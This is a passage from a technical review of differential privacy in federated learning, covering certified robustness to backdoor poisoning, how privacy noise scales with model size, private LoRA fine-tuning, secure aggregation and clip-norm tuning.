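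To classify an input, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and counts how many predict each class. It returns the most common prediction, but abstains if that class's lead could be due to chance, at an error tolerance of 0.001.

The attackers plant the backdoor together in one round, and each multiplies its update to outweigh the honest clients. From the next round on, everyone trains on clean data. Let s be the greatest distance by which the attack can move the shared model. The KL between the noisy poisoned and clean models is then s²/(2σ²) in the attack round, and each later round multiplies it by the contraction factor:

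KL ≤ s²/(2σ²) · (2Φ(C/σ) − 1)^(rounds since the attack).

For one attacker, s is twice the product of seven quantities: the attacker's weight in the average, the multiplier on its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate, the poisoned share of each batch, the length of the pattern, and a constant for how fast the gradient changes with the input. Because the loss is smooth and convex, a small enough gradient step never increases the distance between two models, so s stays proportional to the number of local steps. The same property makes the factor of two unnecessary, so the method could certify patterns twice as long.

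A small KL keeps the vote from changing. Suppose the poisoned model gives the winning class a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B. The clean model can have a different winner only if the KL exceeds

−ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²).

This is the smallest KL at which the two classes can tie. If their shares are 70 and 10 per cent, the limit is 0.32, and both classes would have 36 per cent when they tie.

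Xie and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, a one-layer model with a convex loss. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, digits and letters from EMNIST, and loan records divided among clients by US state. The default MNIST setup has 20 clients. One attacker multiplies its update by 10 and poisons five records in each batch of 100 with a pattern of length 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, 30 local steps and σ = 0.01, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.002 on the KL divergence. A prediction that wins the vote by 70 to 10 per cent would stay safe for patterns up to length 1.3.

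The certified length fell with more attackers, more poisoned records or a larger multiplier. It rose with more clients, because each attacker had less weight, and rose far more when the server used an averaging rule that gives outlying updates little weight. More training noise also increased the certified pattern length, but lowered accuracy.

Contraction contributed nothing to these results. C was at least 2 in every run and σ was 0.01 by default, so C/σ was at least 200 and the contraction factor differed from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. Longer training therefore did not raise the greatest certified length. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues in computing Φ, but exact arithmetic would give the same result. They recommend a smaller C/σ to make additional rounds help. For their MNIST model, with 7,850 weights and C = 3 in the attack round, a ratio of 3 would require a noise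 vector about 30 times as long as the clip norm.

They also trained clean and poisoned MNIST models side by side and found that the distance between them shrank after the attack. The factor is so close to 1 that this shrinkage has to come from training on clean data, which draws both models towards the same minimum.

The certificate also has a gap, because the KL bound averages over all the training noise while the 1,000 voters are copies of one trained model. The bound doesn't rule out that two clean runs with different training noise could produce different winners.

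A simpler argument fills the gap for convex losses. If the clean and poisoned runs draw the same noise, later training and clipping don't move their models farther apart, so the final models are at most s apart. This gives the same certificate without a contraction factor, provided the voting noise is at least as large as the training noise. The argument therefore supports the default results, but not the longer patterns that Xie and colleagues certify by raising only the training noise.

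Their constant for the gradient also assumes that each input vector has length at most 1. They justify this by scaling inputs to between 0 and 1, but a vector of 784 pixels in that range can have a length of up to 28. Without further scaling, the certified lengths would be too large.

The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Xie and colleagues respond that analyses of distributed training commonly assume convexity and smoothness. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to compute the gradient constant efficiently for general networks.

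One proposal for attacks that recur at fixed intervals is to apply the bound to each interval in turn and carry over the remaining difference. This should work in principle, but when the factor is near 1, the difference barely shrinks between attacks. The certificate also depends on the attacker's multiplier, learning rate and number of steps. A malicious client chooses these itself, so the server would need some way to limit them.

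### Robustness from client-level privacy

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these restrictions by starting from differential privacy. The server clips each client's update, adds noise to the sum, and tracks the total privacy loss over all rounds. Up to k attackers may change their data and updates in any way.

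Client-level privacy limits how much one client can change the probability of any outcome, including a wrong prediction. For k clients together, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If the limit for one client has ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for five attackers has ε = 5 and δ = 0.0009, and the limit for ten has ε = 10 and δ = 0.13.

If δ is negligible, k attackers can lower the winning class's probability, p_A, and raise the runner-up's, p_B, by a factor of at most e^(kε) each. They cannot change the prediction if p_A is more than e^(2kε) times p_B. If p_A is 70 per cent and p_B is 10 per cent, this requires kε to be below 0.97. With the ε of 4.6 that McMahan, Ramage and colleagues report for their language model, p_A would have to be about 10,000 times p_B to guarantee the prediction against a single attacker. Both probabilities are over the randomness of the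 whole training process, so estimating them takes many training runs.

The experiments use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR, and a dataset of tweets, with five kinds of poisoning attack. Besides certified predictions, the paper covers *certified attack inefficacy*, a lower limit on how far the attackers fall short of their goal. Stronger privacy always raised this limit, but it helped certified predictions only up to a point. Beyond that point, the noise made the model so inaccurate that the winning class lost its lead. Larger differences between the clients' data also made the model less accurate, and it could then tolerate fewer attackers.

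## Why does the same guarantee cost more accuracy in a larger model?

Every weight receives its own noise, so the noise vector gets longer as the model grows, while clipping limits each client's update to the same maximum length. The extra noise does not strengthen the privacy guarantee, but it disturbs training because it moves the model in all d directions.

### How the noise outgrows the signal

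The noise vector has length about σ√d, and the clipped vectors of n clients add up to a vector of length at most nC. If the server adds the noise to this sum, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most

nC/(σ√d).

Dividing the noisy sum by n to get an average doesn't change the ratio or the privacy. A limit of 1 requires n = (σ/C)√d clients, so a model with 100 times as many weights needs 10 times as many clients.

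The table uses σ = C, which gives μ = 1 for a single release if the neighbouring dataset lacks one client. The last column uses σ = 31.6C, the noise level needed to keep μ at 1 over 1,000 rounds in which every client takes part.

| Weights (d) | Length of the noise | Highest ratio with 1,000 clients | Clients for a ratio of 1, one round | Clients for a ratio of 1, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
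| 10⁴ | 100C | 10 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000C | 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10⁹ | 31,600C | 0.03 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio reaches these values only if every client's vector has length C and all the vectors point the same way. If they were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have length √n · C. The ratio for 1,000 clients and a million weights would then be 0.03 instead of 1.

### What a low ratio does to training

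Suppose each client sends one gradient and none is long enough to be clipped. Let g be the average gradient and τ = σ/n the noise on each weight of the average. If the loss has curvature at most L in every direction, a step with learning rate η changes the loss on average by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½η²L(‖g‖² + dτ²).

The noise does not appear in the first term because it is as likely to move the model up the slope of the loss as down it, so these effects cancel on average. It appears in the second term because a random step raises the loss on average where the loss surface curves upward, and the noise in every weight adds to that increase.

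With the best learning rate, noise reduces the guaranteed improvement to a fraction ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of its value without noise, where ρ = ‖g‖/(τ√d) is the actual signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 10 preserves 99 per cent of the improvement, a ratio of 1 preserves half, and a ratio of 0.03 preserves about a thousandth.

Training for longer doesn't make up the difference. When ρ is small, the improvement per round is proportional to 1/σ². To keep μ fixed over T rounds, σ² has to grow in proportion to T, so the total improvement stays about the same for any T. This total is proportional to n²μ²/d, so more clients or weaker privacy can raise it.

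### Error bounds that contain d

Zhang, Chen and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for federated averaging with clipped updates. They bound the average squared length of the gradient during training, which is small when the model is near a point where the loss is flat. Let S be the product of the client and server learning rates, the local steps per round and the number of rounds. Apart from constants and the usual error terms of federated averaging, their bound is

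1/S + S · d ln(1/δ)/(n²ε²).

The first term falls as training continues, while the privacy term grows and is linear in d. The best S balances the two and gives an error proportional to √(d ln(1/δ))/(nε). A larger model reaches this balance at a smaller S, so training has to stop earlier or use smaller steps.

The bound holds for non-convex losses, but only if the losses are smooth, the gradients have limited length, and C is large enough that clipping never shortens an update. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a large model must do badly.

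Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) proved that some problems do have an unavoidable cost that grows with d. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, give the result in its current form. It concerns convex losses whose gradients have length at most G, with the weights confined to a region of diameter R. In the worst case, the best private algorithm trained on N records ends with a loss above the minimum by an amount proportional to

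G · R · √(d ln(1/δ))/(Nε).

The result is for central training, where one party holds all the data. It also applies to federated training that protects individual records, because a central party could simulate all the clients.

The proof uses a problem in which optimising the model amounts to estimating d averages. Each record x has d entries of +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is −⟨w, x⟩ for a weight vector w of length at most 1. The best w points in the direction of the average record, whose entries are the d averages, so a nearly optimal w reveals much about all of them.

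Fingerprinting codes, originally devised to trace pirated copies, then show that such a w reveals which records it was computed from. An attacker rescales the entries to +1 and −1 and scores each record by how well it matches the published w, after subtracting the part of the match that the overall column averages explain. If w is accurate, the records in the dataset have an average score of roughly d/N. A record from outside the dataset scores around zero, with a random spread of roughly √d. If N is well below √d, the attacker can tell the two groups apart, which differential privacy forbids. An accurate private answer therefore needs at least about √d records, or about √d/ε when ε is small.

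Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, ask how close federated training can get to the true weights of a statistical model such as a logistic regression. In their setting, n clients hold N records in equal shares, and each client adds noise to protect its records even from the server. Apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable squared error, summed over all weights, is

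d/N + nd²/(N²μ²).

The first term is the ordinary error from a limited sample. The second term has two factors of d, one of which is the number of weights that receive noise. The other comes from the clip norm, which is raised in proportion to √d because a gradient with more entries of the same typical size is longer. The noise variance on each weight therefore grows in proportion to d.

Privacy therefore makes records count for less in a larger model. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a client with m records contributes as much as min(m, m²μ²/d) records would without privacy. At μ = 0.1, a client's 10,000 records count as 1,000 in a model with 1,000 weights and as 100 in a model with 10,000 weights.

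Auddy and colleagues assume that the expected loss is strongly convex and smooth, that the weights lie in a bounded convex set, and that gradients and curvatures are rarely far from their averages. Their lower limit applies to μ below 1 and to procedures that use fresh records in every round. The matching upper limit for their basic algorithm holds only if each client has a number of records at least proportional to d, or roughly a million records per client for a network with a million weights. They state that the bounds do not hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

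### Measured losses in small networks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks of different sizes lost to noise. They used 1,920 clients, of whom 80 took part in each round, and protected each client's whole dataset with δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when noise was added after clipping, and its final accuracy with both clipping and noise.

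| Dataset | Network | Weights | ε | Lost to noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | Two-layer network | 159,000 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 91.9% |
| EMNIST digits | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 1.5 | 1.62 | 95.8% |
| EMNIST digits | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.5 | 0.16 | 94.8% |
| EMNIST digits | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 5 | 3.76 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-layer network | 616,000 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 43.6% |
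| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 3.3 million | 1.5 | −0.18 | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 1.5 | 5.15 | 70.7% |

ResNet-18, the largest network, loses the most accuracy to noise on both datasets, even though it has a weaker guarantee on the digits. But AlexNet loses less than networks with fewer weights, so size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a network loses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that depth matters too, because the constant L in their bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

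A larger network can still be the better choice even if it loses more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 is still the most accurate network because it led by more than 10 points before clipping and noise. It had no such lead on the easier task of classifying digits, where it is the least accurate after clipping and noise.

These losses are much smaller than you would expect from the lengths of the vectors. With σ = C and 80 clients, the signal-to-noise ratio for ResNet-18 is at most 0.024, which would leave less than a thousandth of the guaranteed improvement per step. If the loss curved equally in every direction, a network trained under those conditions should hardly learn anything.

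### Directions in which noise does little harm

In most networks, the loss curves strongly in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. Noise in the nearly flat directions moves the weights but barely changes the loss. If the curvature in direction i is h_i, noise in a single step raises the expected loss by ½η²τ² · Σh_i. The earlier estimate used dL in place of this sum.

Dividing Σh_i by the largest curvature gives an effective dimension, which is the number of directions with that curvature that would cause the same harm. If the k-th most curved direction has curvature 1/k, the effective dimension is about 14 for a million weights and 21 for a billion. Li and colleagues cite a proof for convex losses in which a bound on Σh_i replaces d.

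Their own theorem uses the gradients instead of the curvature. Let G_k be the greatest length that a gradient of the average loss can have outside a well-chosen set of k directions. Suppose G_k falls at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above ½. The excess loss is then at most a constant times

G₀ · D · (√ln(1/δ)/(Nε))^(2c/(1 + 2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The dimension has disappeared.

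The proof splits the error into two parts. One comes from noise in the k important directions and is proportional to √k. The other comes from the gradient outside those directions and is proportional to 1/k^c. The bound uses the k that minimises their sum. For example, if Nε/√ln(1/δ) is 1,000 and c is 1, the best k is about 100, and each part is about 0.01 in units of G₀D. The worst-case formula for a million weights gives 1 in the same units, which is too large to guarantee anything.

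The theorem requires a convex loss and at least on the order of d steps, so the computation still grows with the size of the model. It also requires that the weights not be confined to a fixed region. Model clipping breaks this condition by limiting the length of the weight vector. Noise in the flat directions makes the vector longer, and when clipping scales it back down, the useful part of the weights shrinks too.

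Li and colleagues tested the idea on a convex problem by privately estimating a geometric median from 10,000 records at ε = 2. The error grew with the dimension when all directions mattered equally, but stayed nearly constant when importance declined from one direction to the next. In the two declining cases they tested, G_k falls only as k^(−1/4) and k^(−1/2), more slowly than the theorem requires, so the theorem's condition may be stricter than necessary.

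They also fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Training about 7 million of its weights at ε = 8 gave about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent without privacy. They then found the main directions of 2,000 gradients from this training and trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions. They still added noise to all 7 million weights, and the model reached its original accuracy.

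This is good evidence that the useful signal occupied few directions, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's condition. The strength of the k-th direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If that pattern continued, the typical length of the gradient outside the top k directions would fall as about k^(−0.1), far more slowly than the theorem requires. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is not a complete validation.

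### Pretraining and very large batches

Pretraining puts a model close to good weights before private training begins, so D is smaller and the model has less to learn from noisy updates. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained language models came close to non-private accuracy at ε between 2 and 6, and performance improved with the quality of the pretrained model. Better pretrained models tend to be larger, so in these experiments accuracy under privacy could rise with size.

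When only fine-tuning is private, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, warn that the pretrained model may already have memorised personal information, which private fine-tuning does not erase. They therefore trained a language model with a billion weights under differential privacy from the start. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model trained this way.

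Google trained VaultGemma centrally, so it is evidence about scale but not about federated learning. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the same text appears in several sequences, each copy counts as a separate unit.

Very large batches made this possible. An average step used 517,989 sequences. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise vector was about 19,400 times as long as the clip norm, so the signal-to-noise ratio could be as high as 27. A batch of 1,000 sequences with the same noise would have had a ratio of at most 0.05. A federated version that protects whole clients would need about 518,000 clients in every round to match this batch.

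Such batches require a lot of computation. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times its 13-trillion-token dataset. Sinha and colleagues planned the run with formulas that predict the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The predicted loss was within one per cent of the actual loss.

The table compares percentage scores on three standard tests with those of two non-private models, Gemma 3 1B and the older GPT-2.

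| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older architecture and training recipe rather than from privacy. The comparison also covers only one private model, so it can't show how the accuracy lost to privacy changes with d.

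### Training a small adapter instead of the whole model

A client can shorten the noise vector by training fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall matrix B with r columns and a wide matrix A with r rows. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 8, the two factors have 16,384 entries instead of 1,048,576. At the same σ, the noise on the factors is an eighth as long as the noise on the full matrix.

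*Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with adapters on Reddit posts and photographs, adding noise to the combined update. Privacy reduced the accuracy of full fine-tuning much more than that of adapters.

Noise on the factors has a less predictable effect on the model, however, because the model uses their product. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, write noise on both factors as ξ_B and ξ_A and multiply out:

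(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) = BA + ξ_B A + B ξ_A + ξ_B ξ_A.

The last term is a product of two noise matrices, so it isn't Gaussian and grows with the square of the noise level. If the noise in each entry of the factors has standard deviation s, each entry of ξ_B ξ_A is a sum of r random products and has standard deviation s²√r. Noise added directly to the full matrix would have standard deviation s. The product term alone is larger than this direct noise when s exceeds 1/√r, which is 0.35 for r = 8.

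Sun and colleagues calculate that a noise multiplier of 0.99 makes the noise from LoRA about three times that of full fine-tuning, but they treat the noise multiplier as the noise on the weights. In training, the noise added at each step is the multiplier times the clip norm and the learning rate, divided by the batch size. With the largest clip norm and learning rate they tried for LoRA and their batches of 200, one step adds noise of 0.005 to each entry. After 10,000 steps with averaging over three clients, the noise would accumulate to about 0.29 if training did nothing to counteract it. Even then, the product term would be smaller than the noise from full fine-tuning at the same s.

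LoRA has another problem in federated learning, even without noise. The server averages the B factors and the A factors separately, and multiplying these averages generally doesn't give the average of the clients' corrections BA. Suppose one client has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1. Each client's correction is 1, but the averages of B and A are both 0, so the shared model gets a correction of 0.

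Sun and colleagues' method, FFA-LoRA, solves both problems by freezing A at its random starting values A₀ and training only B. The noise then enters the model only through ξ_B A₀, which is Gaussian. Averaging also becomes exact, because all clients share the same A₀. Freezing A halves the number of trained weights, but it restricts every correction to combinations of r fixed random rows, so training can't reach the best correction if it needs other rows.

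They compared the two methods on RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights. Three clients with different mixes of labels trained adapters with r = 8, and each client added its own noise to protect individual records. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 runs for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and for classifying film reviews (SST-2).

| ε | MNLI, LoRA | MNLI, FFA-LoRA | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, FFA-LoRA |
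|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 82.0% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 39.5% | 78.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 77.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 75.1% | 92.1% | 92.5% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so LoRA at ε = 1 does no better than guessing. On SST-2, LoRA and FFA-LoRA are almost equal, and privacy lowers accuracy by about two points. LoRA was already unstable on MNLI without privacy, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs, against 1.1 for FFA-LoRA. The averaging error probably accounts for some of LoRA's collapse on MNLI, and the noise makes that error worse.

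Shrinking the adapter further did not improve accuracy. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, LoRA at ε = 1 reached about 81 per cent with r = 16 or r = 8, but only 58 per cent with r = 4 or r = 2. FFA-LoRA stayed between 82 and 83 per cent at all four sizes. Accuracy therefore depends on more than the noise length σ√d, which is lowest for the smallest adapters.

### Newer adapter methods

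*DEeR* (2024) reports an experiment with 12 clients and medical images in which the terms with a single noise factor, ξ_B A and B ξ_A, kept growing from round to round when clients trained both A and B. They grew faster at smaller ε. According to the paper, FFA-LoRA's freezing of A removes B ξ_A and keeps A from growing, but noise still accumulates in B.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, keep both factors trainable but update B in one local step and A in the next. This eliminates the product of two noises only within a single step, though they argue that it eliminates the product altogether. B still contains its earlier noise when A receives new noise, so the product returns from the second step on. However, the next gradient reflects the earlier noise, so training has a chance to correct it.

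Their method nevertheless beat the best competing one by 16.83 per cent in test accuracy when they fine-tuned Swin-B, an image model with about 88 million weights, to protect individual records at ε = 1. The training data was Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They also measured the greatest curvature of the loss after training on CIFAR-100, another set of photographs. At ε = 1, it was 65 with alternating updates and 102 with simultaneous ones, and it was lower for both methods without privacy. Noise does more harm when curvature is higher, so flatter solutions may explain part of the gain.

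If clients trust the server with their unprotected updates, it can avoid the averaging error without freezing anything. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (Tran, Milanova and Patterson, 2026) presents FedPower, in which the server multiplies out each client's BA, clips the product and averages the results. The server then splits the average into new factors by an iterative method and adds noise before the last step, so it never multiplies two noisy factors. Tran and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier private adapters on four language tasks.

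### Random projections and sparse updates

A client can also compress its update from d numbers to k, but this improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if the compressed update keeps more than a fraction k/d of the signal's squared length. If the client sends k entries chosen at random, the signal and the noise each keep a fraction k/d of their squared length on average, so the ratio stays the same.

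A random projection has a similar limit. The client multiplies its update by a random k × d matrix whose columns have length 1, and the server multiplies the result by the transpose to get back to d weights. If the client adds noise of standard deviation σ to each of the k projected numbers, every weight also gets noise of standard deviation σ, so the noise in the model is still about σ√d long. The projection also introduces an error about √(d/k) times as long as the update, or about 10 times as long if the client sends one number for every 100 weights.

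*FED-DPROC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) uses such projections to reduce communication and resist malicious clients, with each client adding noise before projecting. The projection approximately preserves the distances between the clients' vectors, which the server needs to spot outliers. The k required for this depends on the number of vectors and the permitted error but not on d, although the harm done by the noise still depends on d.

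Keeping the largest entries of an update preserves more of the signal than keeping a random subset, but the selection depends on private data and can leak information. Selecting entries after adding noise leaks nothing more, but it favours entries where the noise is large. Choosing good directions in advance avoids both problems. Li and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind needed public data to show any improvement.

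## Who adds the noise, and how are its size and the clip norm chosen?

The amount of noise in the shared model depends on who adds it. For the same guarantee, the squared error of the average is n times as large when n clients each add enough noise to protect their own vector as when one party adds noise to the sum.

### Three places to add the noise

Suppose n clients clip their vectors to length C and the server needs the average. Let the neighbouring dataset replace one client's vector with zero, so that Δ = C. (Swapping one client for another would double Δ in all three arrangements and leave the comparison unchanged.)

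With local noise, every upload is a release of its own, so each client needs σ = C/μ on every weight. Independent variances add up, which gives the sum a noise variance of nC²/μ² on each weight. Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², and over d weights the average has an expected squared error of

dC²/(nμ²).

With central noise, the server receives the exact vectors and adds noise with σ = C/μ once, to the sum. The squared error of the average is then

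dC²/(n²μ²),

which is n times smaller. With distributed noise, each client adds only a share, with standard deviation C/(μ√n). The n shares add up to the same noise as in the central case, provided that nobody sees an upload by itself. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum, is meant to ensure this.

The table uses C = 1, μ = 1, a million weights and 6,500 clients. The average update has length at most 1.

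| Arrangement | Noise each client adds per weight | Noise on the sum per weight | Length of the noise in the average | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 81 | 12.4 | The server and everyone after it |
| Central | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | People who see only the released models |
| Distributed | 0.012 | 1 | 0.15 | The server too, if the protocol holds and enough clients are honest |

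With local noise, each round would need 6,500², or about 42 million, clients to be as accurate as a round with central noise and 6,500 clients. The factor n also applies when clients protect single records, although the sensitivity is then smaller.

In the distributed arrangement, one client's share of the noise hardly protects that client on its own. Against anyone who saw the client's individual upload, μ would be √6,500 ≈ 81. The guarantee also weakens if some clients leave out their share or reveal it to the server. If half the shares are missing, μ rises by a factor of 1.41. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, therefore count only trustworthy clients in n. They criticise an earlier proposal in which all clients generated the same noise from a shared secret seed, because a single curious client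 could break the guarantee.

### Secure aggregation and integer noise

In secure aggregation, clients hide their numbers behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold 12, 30 and 5 and calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Their masks are 57, 81 and 62, which add up to 200, or 0 modulo 100. Each client adds its mask to its number, so they upload 69, 11 and 67. Each upload alone is a uniformly random number, but the three add up to 147, or 47 modulo 100, which is the true sum.

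Secure aggregation alone gives no privacy guarantee because it reveals the exact sum. An observer who knows the other clients' vectors can subtract them to recover the remaining one. Even without that knowledge, the sum can expose one person if only one phone in a round has trained on a certain rare word, because the part of the sum for that word comes from that phone alone. The other clients' updates often act like noise, but nobody can guarantee how much.

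The masks work because they are uniformly random over a finite set of integers, and no such distribution exists over all real numbers. Clients must therefore turn their weights into integers. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounding creates a difficulty, because a sum of rounded numbers is not the rounded sum, so the usual analysis of Gaussian noise on the sum no longer applies. Kairouz and colleagues use discrete Gaussian noise instead, which takes the integer x with probability proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²). Each client does the following:

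1. It clips its vector to length C and divides it by a grid spacing γ.
2. It rotates the vector with a random rotation that all clients share, which spreads the length evenly over the entries.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30 per cent and 42 otherwise. If the rounded vector is too long, the client rounds again.
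4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise and reduces every entry modulo M.

After secure aggregation, the server reverses the rotation and the scaling.

Unlike the sum of ordinary Gaussians, the sum of discrete Gaussians is only approximately another Gaussian of the same kind, but the approximation is very close. If each client's noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 grid steps, the mismatch adds only about 10⁻⁹ to μ for a model with a million weights.

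Rounding makes the sensitivity depend on the dimension again. It moves each entry by less than one grid step γ, so it can lengthen the vector by up to γ√d. The repeated rounding in step 3 limits the squared length to about C² + γ²d/4. With C = 1 and a million weights, the sensitivity rises to about 1.12 for γ = 0.001 and 1.001 for γ = 0.0001. To keep the percentage increase fixed as d grows, γ has to shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

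A finer grid needs larger integers. A message takes d · log₂M bits, and M must be large enough that the noisy sum rarely wraps around. Apart from logarithmic factors, M has to be at least

n + √d/μ + √(μ²n³/d).

The first term makes room for the clients' rounded entries and the second for the noise, both measured in grid steps. The third keeps the combined rounding error of n clients below the privacy noise. A model with 100 times as many weights therefore needs at most about 3.3 more bits per weight, and the size of the whole message grows only slightly faster than d. In experiments by Kairouz and colleagues, training with 16 bits per weight, which is a two-megabyte upload for a million weights, nearly matched the accuracy of central Gaussian noise.

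### What the clip norm trades off

The noise grows in proportion to C, while a low C biases the average against clients with long updates. Suppose z = 1 and the model has 10,000 weights. Ninety clients have updates of length 1 in one direction, and ten have updates of length 10 in a perpendicular direction. The true average is 0.9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. With C = 10, clipping changes nothing, but the noise in the average has length 10, much longer than the true average. With C = 1, the noise has length 1, but the average in the second direction falls from 1 to 0.1.

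Lowering C below 1 in this example shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the server can undo the change with a higher learning rate. The choice of C matters mainly when C is within the range of the clients' update lengths.

A client can also normalise its update, scaling it to length C even if it was shorter. The sensitivity stays the same and longer updates no longer outweigh shorter ones, but the size of each client's original update is lost. With a single weight, every normalised update is either +C or −C, so small steps take the model to the median of the clients' best values instead of the mean. In the earlier example with best values of −0.5, −0.5 and 7, the model would settle near −0.5, although the optimum is 2.

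### Estimating the clip norm during training

Suitable clip norms differ widely between tasks. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, tested fixed clip norms from 0.22 to 135 on six federated tasks. They propose making C follow a chosen quantile of the update lengths, such as the median.

Each client sends one extra bit, which states whether its update was at most C long. The server adds Gaussian noise to the count of these bits and divides by the number of clients. It then multiplies C by

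e^(−0.2 · (noisy share − target share)).

If the target is the median and 70 per cent of updates are shorter than C, then C falls by 4 per cent. If every update is longer than C, then C grows tenfold in about 23 rounds. Andrew and colleagues start with a low C because a high starting value could add too much noise to the model before C adapts.

The bits come from private data, so the method has to pay for them. The server can subtract one half from each bit, which limits a client's effect on the count to one half. If the noise on the count has standard deviation σ_b, the vector needs a noise multiplier of

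(1/z² − 1/(2σ_b)²)^(−1/2)

to keep the whole round at z. With 100 clients, z = 1 and σ_b = 5, this is 1.005, so adaptive clipping costs half a per cent more noise. With 6,500 clients, z = 7 and σ_b = 325, it costs less than a hundredth of a per cent. A single count is cheap to protect because, unlike the update, it has only one coordinate for noise to disturb.

On five of the six tasks, clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed norm chosen in hindsight. But a fixed quantile clips the same share of updates throughout training. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the resulting bias never disappears, and proposes changing the quantile during training.

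Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, found that a fixed clip norm did as well as adaptive clipping or slightly better on Google's keyboard, Gboard. With adaptive clipping, one German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. This could happen through a feedback loop in which noise makes the model worse, a worse model produces longer updates, and longer updates raise C and therefore the noise. Xu and colleagues now use adaptive clipping in small trial runs with 500 clients per round, then fix C for the final run. They do not count the privacy loss from this tuning in their guarantees.

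### Do newer adaptive schemes pay for the data they use?

Calculating a clip norm from already noised gradients causes no further privacy loss, because processing a private release cannot make it reveal more. *Adap DP-FL* (2022) relies on this argument and sets a client's clip norm to a constant α times the length of that client's noisy gradients in the previous round.

In a large model, however, this length is mostly noise. The average of B clipped gradients has noise of length zC√d/B, which is 4.5C for z = 1, batches of 100 and the digit classifier's 203,530 weights. C would therefore grow in every round unless α is below 0.22, regardless of the gradients. The client could correct for this by subtracting the expected squared length of the noise, which it knows.

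In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), clients also train with noised gradients, and the server uses the median length of the uploaded updates as the next clipping threshold. Computing the median adds no privacy loss either, though the lengths again include the noise. But each client also uploads a score for how well the model performs on its private validation data, and the server uses these scores to weight the clients. The clients add no noise to these scores, so the stated ε = 8 cannot cover the whole scheme.

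The unprotected part also belongs to the component that improves accuracy most, the changes to the averaging step. On CIFAR-10, the full scheme reached 81.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.4 per cent without adaptive clipping, and to 72.2 per cent without the weighting and the other averaging changes.

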